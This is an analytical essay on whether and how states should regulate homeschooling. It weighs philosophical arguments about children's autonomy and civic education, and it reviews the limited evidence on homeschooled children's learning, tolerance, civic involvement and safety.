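Frank Dietrich's *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority* (2021) makes a less demanding argument of this kind. Dietrich concedes that people can live rich lives without ever questioning what their parents taught them, but he asks what happens to those who stop believing it.

Dietrich concludes that the capacity to revise a life plan is valuable for the children of devout parents as well as secular ones, because no parents can be sure that their child will keep the beliefs they teach. A woman raised in a strict religious community may discover that her father, who taught her its values, is violent. Her community may predict the date the world will end and be wrong. Or she may meet people who live differently and envy them. Unless she can examine what she learned as a child, she will not understand why she feels estranged from it. She may also spend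 decades in a life she no longer believes in if she cannot imagine another.

Dietrich argues that parents must prepare a child for a misfortune only if the harm would be serious and there is a realistic chance of it. Parents need not provide wilderness survival training, because civilization is unlikely to collapse soon, or insurance for the best cosmetic dentistry, because the harm of going without it is slight. He thinks a crisis of faith meets both conditions in a society where believers constantly see other ways of living, although he acknowledges that nobody has good figures on how often such crises occur.

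Philosophers more often defend autonomy as a means of discovering which life is good. In *Teaching Children How to Think*, Andrew Franklin-Hall criticizes that defense and looks for a better one. Dietrich also avoids it. His argument is closer to a case for insurance, in that someone who never needs the capacity for autonomy loses little by having it.

Devout parents may disagree that their daughter loses little. Dietrich accepts that teaching children to reflect may cause some of the crises it is supposed to help them through. A father who believes that apostates go to hell will think the benefit nowhere near worth the risk. Dietrich's answer draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a liberal state owes a justification only to people who regard their fellow citizens as free and equal. In Dietrich's view, parents who withhold the capacity for reflection so that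 their child cannot leave do not regard her as free. This argument rests on the daughter's freedom rather than on a benefit her father would recognize. A liberal can defend it, but the father is unlikely to find it neutral.

### Does autonomy require engagement with other values?

Dietrich supports Reich's first step but undermines the second. He distinguishes the capacity to reflect from reflecting on any particular subject. He argues that children can develop the capacity by choosing their friends and how to spend their free time, and by sometimes changing their minds. So they do not have to weigh their parents' religion against others, and their parents may teach that God's commands are absolutely binding.

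Dietrich requires parents to let their children have accurate information. They may teach a daughter that divorce is a grave sin, but not that women have no legal right to it, and they may teach creationism as long as they let her learn about evolution. She must be able to find out what she is good at, particularly in subjects such as mathematics and computing that would help her earn a living if she left. Parents may not frighten her so badly that she cannot act on her own judgment. Dietrich would let the state prescribe a basic curriculum and would permit homeschooling within it. He expects that the vast majority of religious families already do enough.

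Dietrich offers no evidence that practice on small decisions prepares anyone for large ones. A boy who has always chosen his own hobbies may still be helpless when he begins to doubt that God exists. Reich's proposal has a similar gap. He wants parents to submit their curriculum for review, choose materials from an approved list or enroll the child in some outside classes. Glanzer compares this to making every child recite the Ten Commandments because we want children to be moral.

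Glanzer also thinks that children can learn to reflect within a single tradition. He cites Chaim Potok's novels *The Chosen* and *The Promise*, whose young characters meet Hasidic rabbis and atheist scholars of Judaism and have to work out their own views. Almost all the characters are Jewish, yet they disagree profoundly. One of those arguments might give a child more practice in thinking than a weekly class on world religions.

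Some parents believe that a child must know one language, culture and set of beliefs well before she can understand another. MacMullen similarly argues that primary schools may immerse children in their parents' religion so that they develop a secure identity. If they are right, Reich's requirement suits a fourteen-year-old better than a six-year-old.

Officials would also struggle to tell whether the requirement had worked. Reich calls measuring children's autonomy a "probably quixotic quest". Kunzman proposes two tests for making a child's interest a legal right: it must be clear what satisfying the interest would involve, and the state must be able to secure it when parents do not. Children have a profound interest in a loving family, but no court could define one or order parents to provide it. Reading passes both tests fairly easily. Thinking for oneself is much more like having a loving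 family, because reasonable people disagree about what it involves and nobody knows what the minimum is.

Reich answers that no regulation guarantees its result, in public schools or at home, and that he would welcome a better proposal. That is a fair response to a demand for certainty, but it includes none of the evidence Glanzer asks for that the required materials make children more autonomous than they would otherwise have been.

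### Which parents would refuse?

Reich's third step, that some homeschooling parents will not engage their children with other values, is almost certainly true. Dietrich says that Old Order Amish, ultra-Orthodox Jewish and some Salafist Muslim communities do not aim to raise children who choose among ways of life. Reich reports that many of the homeschooling advocates he has debated reject personal autonomy as an ideal.

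It is not known how many parents act on that view. Glanzer complains that Reich never identifies homeschooled children who lack minimalist autonomy, and that the one homeschooled child he describes is a girl who rebels against her parents. Reich accepts that home teaching often fosters independence. Parents who want to pass on a religion will not necessarily hide the alternatives. For example, a mother may teach her son that Islam is true and also take him to the public library every Saturday.

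Even if few parents confine their children, the argument would still hold, because each of those children has the same interest in future independence. But the number affects how much the state may require of other families. Listing the subjects a child will study takes an ordinary family about an hour. Submitting every book for approval takes longer and gives officials a say over what the family reads.

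### Galston's objection

The political theorist William Galston denies that a child's interest in autonomy gives the state authority to promote it. He is a value pluralist, which means he believes there are many genuine goods and no single correct ranking of them. *After Autonomy*, a review of his work, explains that he denies any one way of life is the one worth choosing, including a life of autonomous choice. On this view, a state that educates every child to examine and choose her commitments favors people who choose among beliefs over people who keep the faith their family passed down.

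Galston wants the state to leave as much room as it can for different ways of life. In *Parents, Government, and Children* (2012), he treats raising children as part of parents' "expressive liberty", their freedom to live by their own beliefs about what gives life meaning. According to The American Prospect's review of his book *Liberal Pluralism*, he wants the law to presume strongly in favor of parents when they clash with public authorities over education. But he limits parents' liberty because a child is a separate person who may turn out quite unlike them, and because civil order has its own requirements. He would not let parents teach their children to be servile.

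Defenders of autonomy reply that the state can protect people's ability to reconsider their faith without telling them to live as skeptics. Someone with that ability may reconsider her faith and return to it more firmly, or may never see a reason to reconsider it, just as someone who learns to swim may never swim again.

This reply works for Dietrich, who asks only that children gain the capacity for autonomy. It works less well for Reich, who writes that the state should override respect for autonomy "in efforts to foster its exercise". Encouraging people to exercise autonomy is much closer to recommending a way of life. Even if the reply succeeds, the effects on communities may be unequal. If more children are able to leave strict communities, more will probably do so, and some of those communities will shrink. Dietrich follows Rawls in holding that a state can be neutral in its reasons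 and aims but never in its effects, because people who are free to come and go will not spread themselves evenly across communities.

Galston's limit on servility brings him closer to Dietrich than their labels suggest. A child who cannot imagine disagreeing with her parents is servile by most definitions. If Galston would let the state prevent that, he has accepted a small requirement of autonomy, and he and Dietrich disagree mostly about how readily officials should act.

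### Why homeschooling is more exposed than a religious school

Adam Swift, a political philosopher, thinks most liberals defer too much to parents. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, he argues that parents have only the rights they need to give a child a close, loving relationship with an adult who has authority over her. Children need this relationship partly because it teaches them self-control and trust, which they need to become autonomous. But a child who loves and admires her parents wants to please them and be like them, so the relationship also threatens her autonomy.

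Swift would let parents say grace, take a child to church so that she knows what they care about, and hope that she comes to agree. He would not let them use their authority to steer her toward their religion, even if she remained able to reject it. This limit is so strict that he doubts it permits requiring a child to attend weekly services for many years, which would mean that many ordinary religious parents are doing wrong. He does not want the state to police family life, but he believes that banning schools that direct children toward a religion would not violate parents' rights. Galston's objection applies fully to Swift, who admits that his view isn't neutral and that parents who reject the value of autonomy will reject it.

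His account of the parent's influence is persuasive even without that limit, and it explains why homeschooling is a special case. Swift sees school as a corrective to the home. Parents can share their enthusiasms freely because teachers, classmates and classmates' families will show the child something else. In a homeschool, as Reich notes, one person is both parent and teacher. Doubting a lesson about creation might earn a ten-year-old a scolding from her teacher at a religious school, but a homeschooled child who doubts it contradicts her mother, whose approval matters far more to her, and she has no other classroom to go to.

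This concern also applies to parents who are committed atheists or socialists. They have the same emotional influence over their children as religious parents do, and some are just as sure that they are right.

But some religious schools do little to counter a family's influence. Swift points out that private schools can reinforce a family's culture so strongly that a child finds it very hard to gain distance from it. A girl whose teachers, classmates and neighbors all belong to one small sect may be more enclosed than a homeschooled girl who swims for a town team and takes a chemistry class at a community college. A child's independence probably depends more on how many people she knows who think differently, and whom she could trust with her doubts, than on whether she is legally enrolled in a school.

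### Would ordinary schools pass?

Reich wants the state to ensure that no school aims solely to reinforce the outlook of its pupils' parents. Glanzer asks in response who ensures that public schools do not aim solely to reinforce the outlook of the state. Writing in 2008, he notes that China, Cuba and Iran outlawed homeschooling. But Germany, a liberal democracy, also forbids it in nearly all cases. Glanzer also argues that public schools can make pupils servile to one another. A thirteen-year-old who dresses, talks and thinks like her friends may not have reflected on her basic commitments.

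Schinkel agrees that philosophers have looked for threats to autonomy in the wrong place. He wants researchers to study ordinary upbringing and schooling in consumer societies, where he sees many such threats, instead of concentrating on religious education. Swift, who disagrees with both of them about parents, thinks that much of the schooling that governments now tolerate would violate any serious duty to protect autonomy.

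One child's poor education does not excuse a homeschooling parent who keeps another child ignorant of every other way to live. But a state that holds homeschooling parents to a standard of autonomy should hold its own schools to the same standard. No state tests for autonomy in either setting.

A requirement that children learn to think critically about their parents' beliefs would also be hard to enforce. Reich would send children who repeatedly fail in reading to school, which is sensible because schools teach most children to read. If officials somehow established that a fifteen-year-old could not think critically about his parents' beliefs, they would have far less reason to expect the local high school to help. They could more confidently make sure he knows his legal rights, has studied the science his parents reject and has the qualifications to earn a living somewhere else.

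## Does democratic citizenship require that homeschooled children meet other views?

A homeschooled child will grow up to vote, sit on juries and live beside people who do not share her parents' beliefs. Her fellow citizens therefore have an interest in her education, separate from her own interest in independence. Some critics of homeschooling think this civic interest justifies requirements even for parents who teach their children well.

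### Reich's argument about customized education

Reich made the civic case in *The Civic Perils of Homeschooling* (2002), an article for ASCD, an American association of educators. He describes homeschooling as the most extreme form of customization, which he thinks turns education into a consumer good. In his view, education, unlike groceries, isn't only a matter of the buyer's preferences, because schools have always had the further purpose of preparing citizens.

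He objects that homeschooling parents regard the choice of how to educate their children as theirs alone. He does not accuse them of raising materialistic children, and he accepts that many want to protect their children from consumer culture. His objection also applies to families who treat the public school like a menu, sending a child only for chemistry and orchestra.

Reich believes that citizens must treat one another as equals even when their convictions conflict. He argues that to learn this, children should encounter materials, ideas and people that neither they nor their parents chose. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he adds that citizens need some shared experiences, or they will struggle to solve common problems. Finally, he argues that citizens need autonomy.

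Reich says that homeschooled children are the least likely "in principle" to meet anything their parents did not choose, but adds that he has met many who were better prepared for citizenship than the average public school student. His argument is about what full parental control permits, not how often parents use it to shut other people out. The complaint about consumers also applies well beyond homeschooling. Parents who buy a house for its school district are choosing their child's classmates too, and they usually think more about test scores than citizenship.

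### Knowledge, tolerance and contact

The civic argument combines several claims about what a future citizen needs, and parents could easily satisfy one and fail another:

- Knowledge: she must know how government works and what rights people have.
- Tolerance: she must accept that people she disagrees with have the same rights as she does.
- Contact: she must actually meet people who disagree with her.

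Knowledge is the easiest part of civic education to provide at home and to check. A parent with a decent textbook can explain how a bill becomes law, and a short test can show whether the child understood. Even Moschella accepts that a state could in principle test this knowledge. Some homeschooled teenagers learn far more than a test would cover. *The Private Voice* (Dill and Elliot, 2019) describes a student who led a local chapter of Generation Joshua, HSLDA's civic education program, and organized debates between candidates in local elections.

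Tolerance is harder to check because it is an attitude. Researchers who measure it usually define it as a willingness to extend civil liberties to people whose views one rejects. By this definition, a girl can believe that her Hindu neighbor's religion is false and still be tolerant if she would defend his right to build a temple.

Contact with people who hold other views is the most demanding requirement, since a parent cannot supply it from a book. *Homeschooling*, by the law professors Martha Fineman and George Shepherd, opens with Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning that unless children learn together, there is little hope that people will ever learn to live together. He wrote this in 1974, dissenting from a Supreme Court decision that blocked a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools together with those of its suburbs. The schools in that dispute were all public, so his warning applies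 to any system that sorts children by neighborhood.

### May a state require tolerance?

The law professor Catherine Ross argues that a tolerant society need not tolerate parents who teach their children hostility to difference. She would let the state limit such teaching, at least during the hours that parents count as school. Michael Farris, who founded HSLDA and homeschooled his own children, replies to her and other critics in *Tolerance and Liberty* (2013). He says openly that he taught his children that no religion except Christianity leads to God, and he considers it contradictory to suppress that teaching in the name of diversity. Although citizens may require the state to be tolerant, he argues, the state may not require the same of them, because doing so would mean refusing to tolerate some of their beliefs.

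Farris relies on *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag. The Court declared that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. Farris infers that parents have an absolute right to be free of any philosophy the government wants taught. He says that for rules on testing, hours of instruction or teachers' qualifications, courts should instead weigh the parents' right against the government's reasons, which the government must show are compelling.

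He also recalls Oregon's 1922 ban on private schooling, which the Supreme Court later overturned in *Pierce*. The Ku Klux Klan and several Masonic bodies campaigned for the ban. In the official statement for it, supporters proposed mixing foreign-born children with native-born and rich with poor in the public schools "while their minds are plastic", to produce true Americans. John Dewey, the philosopher most closely associated with democratic education, opposed the ban.

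Oregon's 1922 law requiring children to attend public school is a good reason to ask who will decide which families need to mix with others, because the majority that passed it had Catholics in mind. The Ku Klux Klan's support for the law does not discredit the hope that children of different backgrounds will learn together, which Thurgood Marshall shared for opposite reasons.

Farris is persuasive against a rule that parents must teach all religions as equally true. Ross comes close to wanting such a rule when she objects that people who believe in absolute truth must regard other beliefs as mistaken. But everyone regards some beliefs as mistaken, and tolerance would be unnecessary if they didn't. Farris's argument is much weaker against teaching tolerance in a narrower sense, such as a lesson that atheists may vote, publish books and run for office. That lesson describes American law, and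 a child can learn it and pass a test on it without approving of atheism. *Barnette* stopped schools from compelling pupils to profess a belief, but schools have continued to teach the Constitution.

### Can citizenship become a creed?

Glanzer, who opposed Reich on the burden of proof, raises a broader concern about the civic argument in *Saving Democratic Education from Itself* (2013), arguing that education for democracy can itself become a kind of religion. He borrows the theologian Paul Tillich's definition of religion as whatever concerns a person ultimately. Citizenship takes on that role, he says, when educators rank a child's identity as a citizen above everything else she is. He cites Gutmann's phrase "the primacy of political education" as a warning sign.

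Glanzer's evidence comes partly from the philosopher Warren Nord, who searched American textbooks for references to religion. Nord found three in 6,700 pages of economics texts, and religion took up less than 1 percent of the content across all the textbooks. Glanzer concludes that parents who want their children to consider religious answers seriously have to look outside the public schools. He found a similar gap in state laws on character education. None mentioned faith, hope or love as virtues, and only Arizona's mentioned forgiveness.

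Glanzer thinks a democracy depends on families, congregations and other associations to supply ideas of a good life, since a government that respects freedom cannot produce them itself. If the state makes home education imitate public education, those associations lose a place to pass on their ideas, and public schools lose a rival that might expose their faults. He quotes Galston's point that a policy is not legitimate just because it helps create good citizens, since other moral considerations may count against it.

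This objection is sound against anyone who would judge a child's whole education by its civic results, because people also learn poetry, carpentry and prayer for reasons unrelated to voting. But Glanzer's evidence supports allowing homeschooling more than leaving it unregulated. A family that spends two hours a week on how courts and elections work still has the rest of the week for theology. And if textbooks leave pupils ignorant of religion, those pupils will grow up unable to understand their devout neighbors. That is a civic failing, so Reich could cite Nord's page counts as readily as Glanzer does.

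### Teaching one world view and presenting others

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan starts from Rawls's theory of political liberalism, on which citizens should use state power only in ways they can justify to one another. She concludes that parents should have considerable latitude over the world view in which their children are educated, whereas many political liberals conclude that all children should attend common schools. She is writing about state-sponsored schools, but much of her reasoning also applies to homeschooling.

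She calls citizens "reasonable" if they value cooperating on fair terms with people whose convictions differ from theirs. A policy is justified to such citizens only if they can accept it without giving up their own convictions. She then compares four ways to educate a child:

1. Teach only the parents' world view and suppress knowledge of others.
2. Teach about many world views, and present the parents' own as true or best.
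3. Present many world views neutrally.
4. Teach a single world view that the state has selected.

Ebels-Duggan argues that neutral teaching is impossible in practice. Most parents would consider it neutral for a teacher to present a military career as one respectable option among many, but pacifists would consider this false because they believe joining an army is wrong. A teacher who agreed with the pacifists would offend everyone else. Young children also cannot tell the difference between a teacher who treats several religions evenhandedly and one who thinks they are all equally good. On Ebels-Duggan's reading, the Tennessee parents in *Mozert* made this kind of complaint. They told the court they would accept lessons about other beliefs if the teacher also said those beliefs were wrong.

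She therefore prefers the second approach. To show that it is coherent, she points out that we teach children what racists believe and that racists still exist, while making clear that racism is wrong.

The same example also shows a limit, since nobody teaches about racism to encourage cooperation with racists, but a Baptist child has to learn to cooperate with Muslims and atheists. Ebels-Duggan therefore says parents must present other reasonable views charitably and teach respect for the people who hold them, not just warn about their errors. She suggests that a teacher who is open about his convictions may do this better than a neutral one, since pupils can watch him be fair to a position he rejects.

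She gives parents less latitude than the first approach does. She accepts that parents who hide all other views from their children do not value civic cooperation, so they cannot demand that the state justify its policy to them. This makes her conclusion less favorable to unregulated homeschooling than it first appears. She expects reasonable parents to teach respect because she has defined them as people who value it, but that definition does not help an official determine whether a particular father is reasonable.

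A mother teaching her son at home may explain Islam as fairly as she can, but he will not hear a Muslim answer the objections she raises. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from somebody who believes them, not only from their own teachers. If Mill is right, charitable teaching provides most of what tolerance requires, but there is still a case for children to meet people who hold other views.

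### What studies of homeschooled people have found

The best-known study of tolerance, Albert Cheng's *Does Homeschooling or Private Schooling Promote Political Intolerance?* (2014), surveyed 304 of the roughly 4,000 undergraduates at an evangelical Christian university in the western United States. Students chose the group whose beliefs they opposed most. Thirty-six percent chose atheists, 30 percent chose supporters of abortion rights, and 13 percent chose gay-rights activists. Each student then responded to eight statements about the chosen group's liberties, such as whether its members should be able to make a public speech or teach in public schools. Cheng converted the answers to a score from −2 (least tolerant) to 2 (most tolerant), and the average was 0.86.

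Students with more years of homeschooling scored slightly higher, though critics had predicted they would score lower. After Cheng adjusted for family background, religion and politics, each year of homeschooling in place of public school was associated with an extra 0.026 points, or about a third of a point over all 13 years of schooling.

Only 64 of the 304 students had any homeschooling, and only 15 were homeschooled throughout. All 304 had chosen a university that requires students to accept a statement of doctrine and attend chapel, so the sample excludes homeschooled children whose parents kept them away from college. Cheng acknowledges that the university might attract unusually tolerant homeschooled students and unusually intolerant public school graduates, which alone would produce the result. He also suggests that libertarian parents may be more inclined both to homeschool and to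 respect other people's freedom, in which case the tolerance came from the family's politics rather than the teaching.

Cheng compared students who considered their least-liked group equally dangerous. If some homeschooling parents teach their children to see outsiders as a threat, his comparison would exclude part of the resulting harm.

Dill and Elliot conducted 62 interviews between 2013 and 2016 with parents and teenagers from 35 homeschooling families in 11 states to learn how they understand their choice. Many parents said that schools produce conformity, since children copy one another's clothes, phones and opinions, and that a child at home learns to think for herself. Dill and Elliot call this a "private voice", meaning that a family can make a political argument by withdrawing from a public institution. One mother said her children met a greater variety of people than schoolchildren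 do because they spent time with toddlers and the very old.

The teenagers' accounts were not all reassuring. A boy who had attended both public school and a homeschooling cooperative enjoyed thinking for himself at home, but also found it isolating and said that "the one influence that we had was considerably more powerful." Dill and Elliot recruited families through the email lists of homeschooling groups, and they concede that articulate, outward-looking families were more likely to volunteer than isolated ones. They also had no schoolchildren for comparison and did not measure what anyone did as a citizen. The interviews show that some homeschooling parents care about pluralism, but can't be used to estimate how many.

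The largest recent study, Cheng and Angela Watson's *Diverse Outcomes for a Diverse Population* (2025), used an October 2023 survey of 2,350 Americans aged 24 to 39, of whom 181 had been homeschooled for at least one year. Cheng and Watson divided those 181 into three groups of similar size and adjusted for childhood poverty, religious upbringing and other background differences.

| Years of homeschooling | Volunteered in the past year | Gave to charity in the past year |
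|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 42% |
| 1–2 | Just over a third | 50% |
| 3–7 | 23% | 31% |
| 8 or more | Nearly half | 58% |

Adults homeschooled the longest were the most generous with their time and money. But the pattern is uneven, and each homeschooled group had only about 60 people, so a few different answers would noticeably change the percentages.

Among adults who volunteered, 42 percent of the long-term homeschooled group had helped a religious organization other than their own congregation, compared with 19 percent of those with no homeschooling. For nonreligious organizations, the figures were 24 percent and 38 percent. The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguishes ties that bond similar people from ties that bridge social divisions. Work for a religious charity can build either kind, depending on whom it serves, so these figures are weak evidence of how much contact volunteers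 had with people who disagree with them.

Self-selection also affects this survey. Cheng and Watson point out that some parents start homeschooling because their child is being bullied, and the bullying may shape the child's adult life more than the homeschooling does. The survey also left out adults who never completed high school, the group most likely to include any who were badly neglected while homeschooled. Cheng and Watson say they had no measures of voting, knowledge of government or tolerance.

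Other findings on civic involvement conflict. Seiver and Pope surveyed 112 people aged 18 to 25, including 52 former homeschoolers, and found that the homeschooled group volunteered more and participated more in politics. *The Kids Are Alright*, a summary by the pro-homeschooling institute NHERI, reports that the same researchers' follow-up found no significant difference in volunteering, and none in political participation between the homeschooled and the publicly schooled. In an earlier study, NHERI's founder, Brian Ray, surveyed more than 7,000 homeschooled adults and reported high civic involvement, but Dill and Elliot note that his sample was unrepresentative and that he compared it only with national averages. Adults who look back fondly on homeschooling were probably more willing to respond. Dill and Elliot also cite two studies, from 2011 and 2013, in which homeschooled young adults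 were less active in civic life than others.

This research does not support the prediction that homeschooling generally produces intolerant or withdrawn citizens. It is also too weak to show that homeschooling produces good citizens, and the families that most worry critics are the least likely to have taken part.

### One household or many?

A democracy can survive even if a few homeschooled children grow up intolerant. Ebels-Duggan cites MacMullen's argument that a political system can stay robust when some of its citizens lack civic virtue. Every democracy already contains many people who despise their opponents or cannot name their representatives, and most of these people went to school.

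The education scholar Christopher Lubienski describes a harm that depends on how many families homeschool. As Dill and Elliot explain his view, parents who are unhappy with a public school can either leave or stay and complain. Those who leave to homeschool are often the most committed, and as more of them go, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvements. If devout families withdraw, the children from secular homes who remain will also have fewer devout classmates and so meet less disagreement.

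Homeschooling currently takes few children out of school. When 3.4 percent of children are homeschooled, an average class of thirty loses about one pupil. Homeschooling families are also politically mixed. Education Next's *What State Policymakers Should Know About Homeschoolers* reports a national survey in which 44 percent of homeschooling parents were Republicans, compared with 36 percent of the general population. Many homeschooled children also spend time in school. In Cheng and Watson's survey, only 17 percent of adults with any homeschooling had spent all 13 years at home. Parents who leave the schools may also still try to influence education policy. Reich himself quotes a congressman who called homeschoolers the most effective education lobby on Capitol Hill. The loss could still be serious in a small town where a third of the families have left, and a national average would not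 show it.

If homeschooling reduces contact between children with different views only when many families do it, regulating any one family is harder to justify. The parents can truthfully say that their daughter's absence barely changes the local school. That reply does not always succeed. One unpaid tax bill will not close a hospital, but everyone has to pay because the hospital would close if nobody did. A rule requiring contact could be justified in a similar way if the total loss were serious, a gentler policy could not prevent it, and the burden fell on everyone who contributed to it. No study described here shows a loss of that size. The burden would also have to fall on families who choose homogeneous private schools and exclusive suburbs, who together separate far more children from peers unlike them than homeschoolers do.

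Reich also describes a gentler policy, in which districts let homeschooled children take individual classes or join after-school activities. This brings them into contact with other pupils without compelling anyone. He dislikes how some parents pick and choose among these offerings, but even a girl who comes only for orchestra meets classmates her parents did not select.

The case for requiring civic knowledge is based on the child's own interests, so it does not depend on how many families homeschool. Each child will have a vote and legal rights, and she is worse off if she does not know about them, even if she is the only homeschooled child in the state. A government can therefore require her parents to teach her how elections and courts work without first showing that families like hers endanger democracy.

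## What is known about how homeschooled children learn and how safe they are?

Nobody knows what share of homeschooled children cannot read at age ten, or how many suffer abuse. Most of the many studies cover families who were easy to find and willing to answer questions. Glanzer wants the state to prove that most homeschoolers are failing before it regulates them all, but the research so far cannot show whether most are failing.

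### Missing lists and willing families

Researchers usually assess how a group of children is doing by testing a random sample drawn from a complete list. No such list of homeschooled children exists where parents do not have to give notice that they are homeschooling. For the early 2000s, Reich cites estimates of 1.1 million homeschooled children in the United States from the National Center for Education Statistics and 1.7 to 2.1 million from NHERI. Estimates have not converged since. Homeschooling's Invisible Children, a database of abuse cases maintained by the Coalition for Responsible Home Education (CRHE), gives a range of 1.8 to 4.2 million.

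A state that counts withdrawals from school still misses children who never enrolled. Connecticut suggested that homeschooling parents file a form every year, but the news site CT Mirror (2025) reported that the form was optional and that the state did not know how many children had never enrolled in school.

School records can also list teenagers as homeschooled when nobody is teaching them. CRHE describes a high school in central Indiana whose class of 2018 had 271 graduating seniors, 4 dropouts and 108 students recorded as leaving to be homeschooled. When the school began asking departing families for an academic plan, the number of these transfers in the first few months of the school year fell from 53 to zero. Many of the earlier transfers were probably dropouts. A researcher who sampled from that school's list would mistake the outcomes of students who had stopped studying for effects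 of homeschooling.

Without a reliable list, researchers have mostly relied on volunteers. Reich points out that parents who doubt their child will do well on a test are the least likely to come forward. This can greatly inflate the average score. Suppose homeschooled children scored exactly like everyone else, but only the parents of the better-scoring half sent in their results. The average would then be at the 75th percentile nationally.

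### Test scores

Brian Ray, NHERI's founder, has published more studies of homeschooled children's test scores than anyone else. In his studies from 1997 and 2010, homeschooled students tended to score at the 80th percentile or higher. Lawrence Rudner's 1999 study of more than 20,000 homeschooled children found scores between the 70th and 80th percentiles. Hamlin (2024), in *Contemporary Homeschooling, Persistent Debates, and the Need for a New Generation*, objects that these studies used self-reported scores from families who were easy to reach. HSLDA, which campaigns against regulating homeschooling, funded Rudner's study and much of Ray's work.

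The historian Milton Gaither credits Ray's studies with large samples and sophisticated statistics. But his review of the research finds serious flaws in their design, and he says people often use them disingenuously to claim more than they support. He adds that many academics have written about homeschooling mainly to score political points, some of them against it. The favorable results remain popular. Jim Mason of HSLDA, introducing a reply by Ray to a critic, wrote that social scientists have consistently found that homeschooled children do as well as their peers or better.

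Hamlin looked for studies since 2000 that adjusted for differences such as sex, ethnicity and family background. He found few. Four of them, by Belfield, Qaqish, Green-Hennessy, and Wilkens and colleagues, bear on learning:

| Study | Homeschooled participants | Who they were | Compared with other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield (2004) | 6,000 | Took the SAT, a college entrance test, in 2001 | 15 points higher in math, 19 points higher in verbal |
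| Qaqish (2007) | 1,477 | Took the ACT, a rival test, in 2003 | About two fewer correct answers in math |
| Green-Hennessy (2014) | 1,094 | Aged 12–17, in a national survey on drug use, 2002–2011 | Two to three times as likely to report being behind their grade level |
| Wilkens and colleagues (2015) | 190 | Took calculus in college | Higher calculus grades |

Three of these studies include only people who took a college entrance test or reached college calculus. The Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet, who in 2020 proposed a presumptive ban on homeschooling, argues that such samples capture the most successful homeschoolers and miss those most at risk. She is right, and her criticism applies to the unfavorable ACT result as well as the favorable results.

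Green-Hennessy's result is the most worrying of the four because her sample could include teenagers with no plans for college. However, it relies on the teenagers' own reports, and Hamlin notes that a child who learns at home may not know what other children of the same age can do. A fourteen-year-old using a math book labeled for twelve-year-olds may say he is behind even if half the local eighth graders could not do the exercises.

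Studies elsewhere have the same problem with volunteers. The NSW Government's *Academic outcomes of home schooling*, an Australian review, reports that earlier literature reviews tentatively found that homeschooled children do at least as well academically as the average pupil, but also found that participants had volunteered.

### Structured and unstructured teaching

In a small Canadian study, *The Impact of Schooling on Academic Achievement* (2011), Sandra Martin-Chang and two colleagues tested the children themselves instead of relying on scores supplied by parents. They gave seven standardized tests of reading, mathematics and related skills to 37 homeschooled children and 37 public school pupils, aged 5 to 10. They also separated the homeschooled children whose parents used organized lessons from those whose parents did not.

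The 25 homeschooled children with structured lessons outscored the school pupils on most of the tests, while the 12 without structured lessons scored lowest. An average for all 37 would have hidden this difference, so the study is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "homeschoolers".

Test results from only twelve children, whose families volunteered, are a poor basis for judging unschooling. Many unschooling parents also expect their children to learn to read late, and a test at age seven cannot show whether a child will catch up by age twelve. That would require testing the same children again, and Hamlin found no research on academic outcomes that followed homeschooled children over time.

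### Who chooses to homeschool

Even perfect test data on every homeschooled child would not show what effect homeschooling had. Researchers can measure the effect of some popular schools because those schools admit pupils by lottery, so chance alone decides which applicants get in. Hamlin sees no conceivable way to assign children to homeschooling at random, and says nobody has found a natural experiment that could replace a lottery.

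Families who homeschool differ from others in ways that could raise or lower their children's scores. A mother who gives up her job to teach her son might have helped him just as much with his homework if he had stayed in school. Other children leave school because they were already having problems there. In England, the Children's Commissioner's *Lost in Transition* (2024) found that over 80 percent of children who moved into home education had been persistently or severely absent from school the year before. If those children are behind at fourteen, the schooling they missed that year may be the reason. Some of the teenagers in Green-Hennessy's survey may have had a similar history.

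Cheng and Watson found that most homeschooled children also spend some time in school. A college entrance score at seventeen therefore often reflects teaching by both parents and schoolteachers, and most studies do not record how many years each taught the child.

### Adults who were homeschooled

Cardus, a Christian think tank in Canada, has surveyed random samples of adults in the United States and Canada, which avoids some of the problems with volunteer samples. Its results are less favorable to homeschooling than Ray's. Bartholet reports that formerly homeschooled adults were less likely to enter college than those from public schools, and that those who did enter attended less prestigious colleges. Hamlin reports that fewer had completed a four-year degree by age 24, and that they reported more divorce and less self-direction.

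The Cardus survey had a large, random sample, which is why Bartholet considers the study significant, but few of the people in it were homeschooled. Uecker and Hill had only 82 when they analyzed Cardus data in 2014. Hamlin also complains that the Cardus reports describe their methods vaguely and leave out standard data tables, so other researchers cannot properly check them. The American sample consisted of high school graduates, which would exclude anyone whose home education had failed completely.

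It is also debatable whether less college means a worse education. Some parents homeschool so that their children will be devout or close to their families, and they may be happy to see a son become a carpenter near home. Hamlin recommends that researchers measure what these families value alongside grades and degrees. That seems right for judging whether homeschooling meets the parents' goals, but it could still fail a daughter who wanted to become an engineer and never learned algebra.

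In 2022, Hamlin and Cheng compared 95 formerly homeschooled adults with one another. They found no difference in college attendance, income, marriage or well-being between those homeschooled for one or two years and those homeschooled for ten to twelve. If homeschooling had a large effect, good or bad, more years of it should usually have had more effect. But with so few people, they could have missed all but large differences.

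### Why a count of tragic cases gives no rate

Abuse is harder to study than reading because abusers hide it. Official figures depend on someone reporting a suspicion to a child protection agency, and in 2016 American school staff made 18.9 percent of these reports, more than any other group. Bartholet points out that school staff do not observe homeschooled children. A low official rate of abuse among these children would therefore be weak evidence that they were safe.

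Public debate relies mostly on individual cases. In March 2025, news media reported that a man had been rescued in Waterbury, Connecticut, whose stepmother had allegedly held him captive for about 20 years after he was withdrawn from school around fifth grade. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarizes testimony from CRHE, which collects such cases, that its database included more than 500 publicly documented cases of abuse and neglect, with over 230 deaths.

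Parents and legislators cannot tell from those numbers whether homeschooled children are in more danger than others. That would require dividing the cases by the number of homeschooled children over the same years and comparing the result with the same rate for children in school. The number of homeschooled children is uncertain by a factor of two, and a database of publicly documented cases misses any that never became public.

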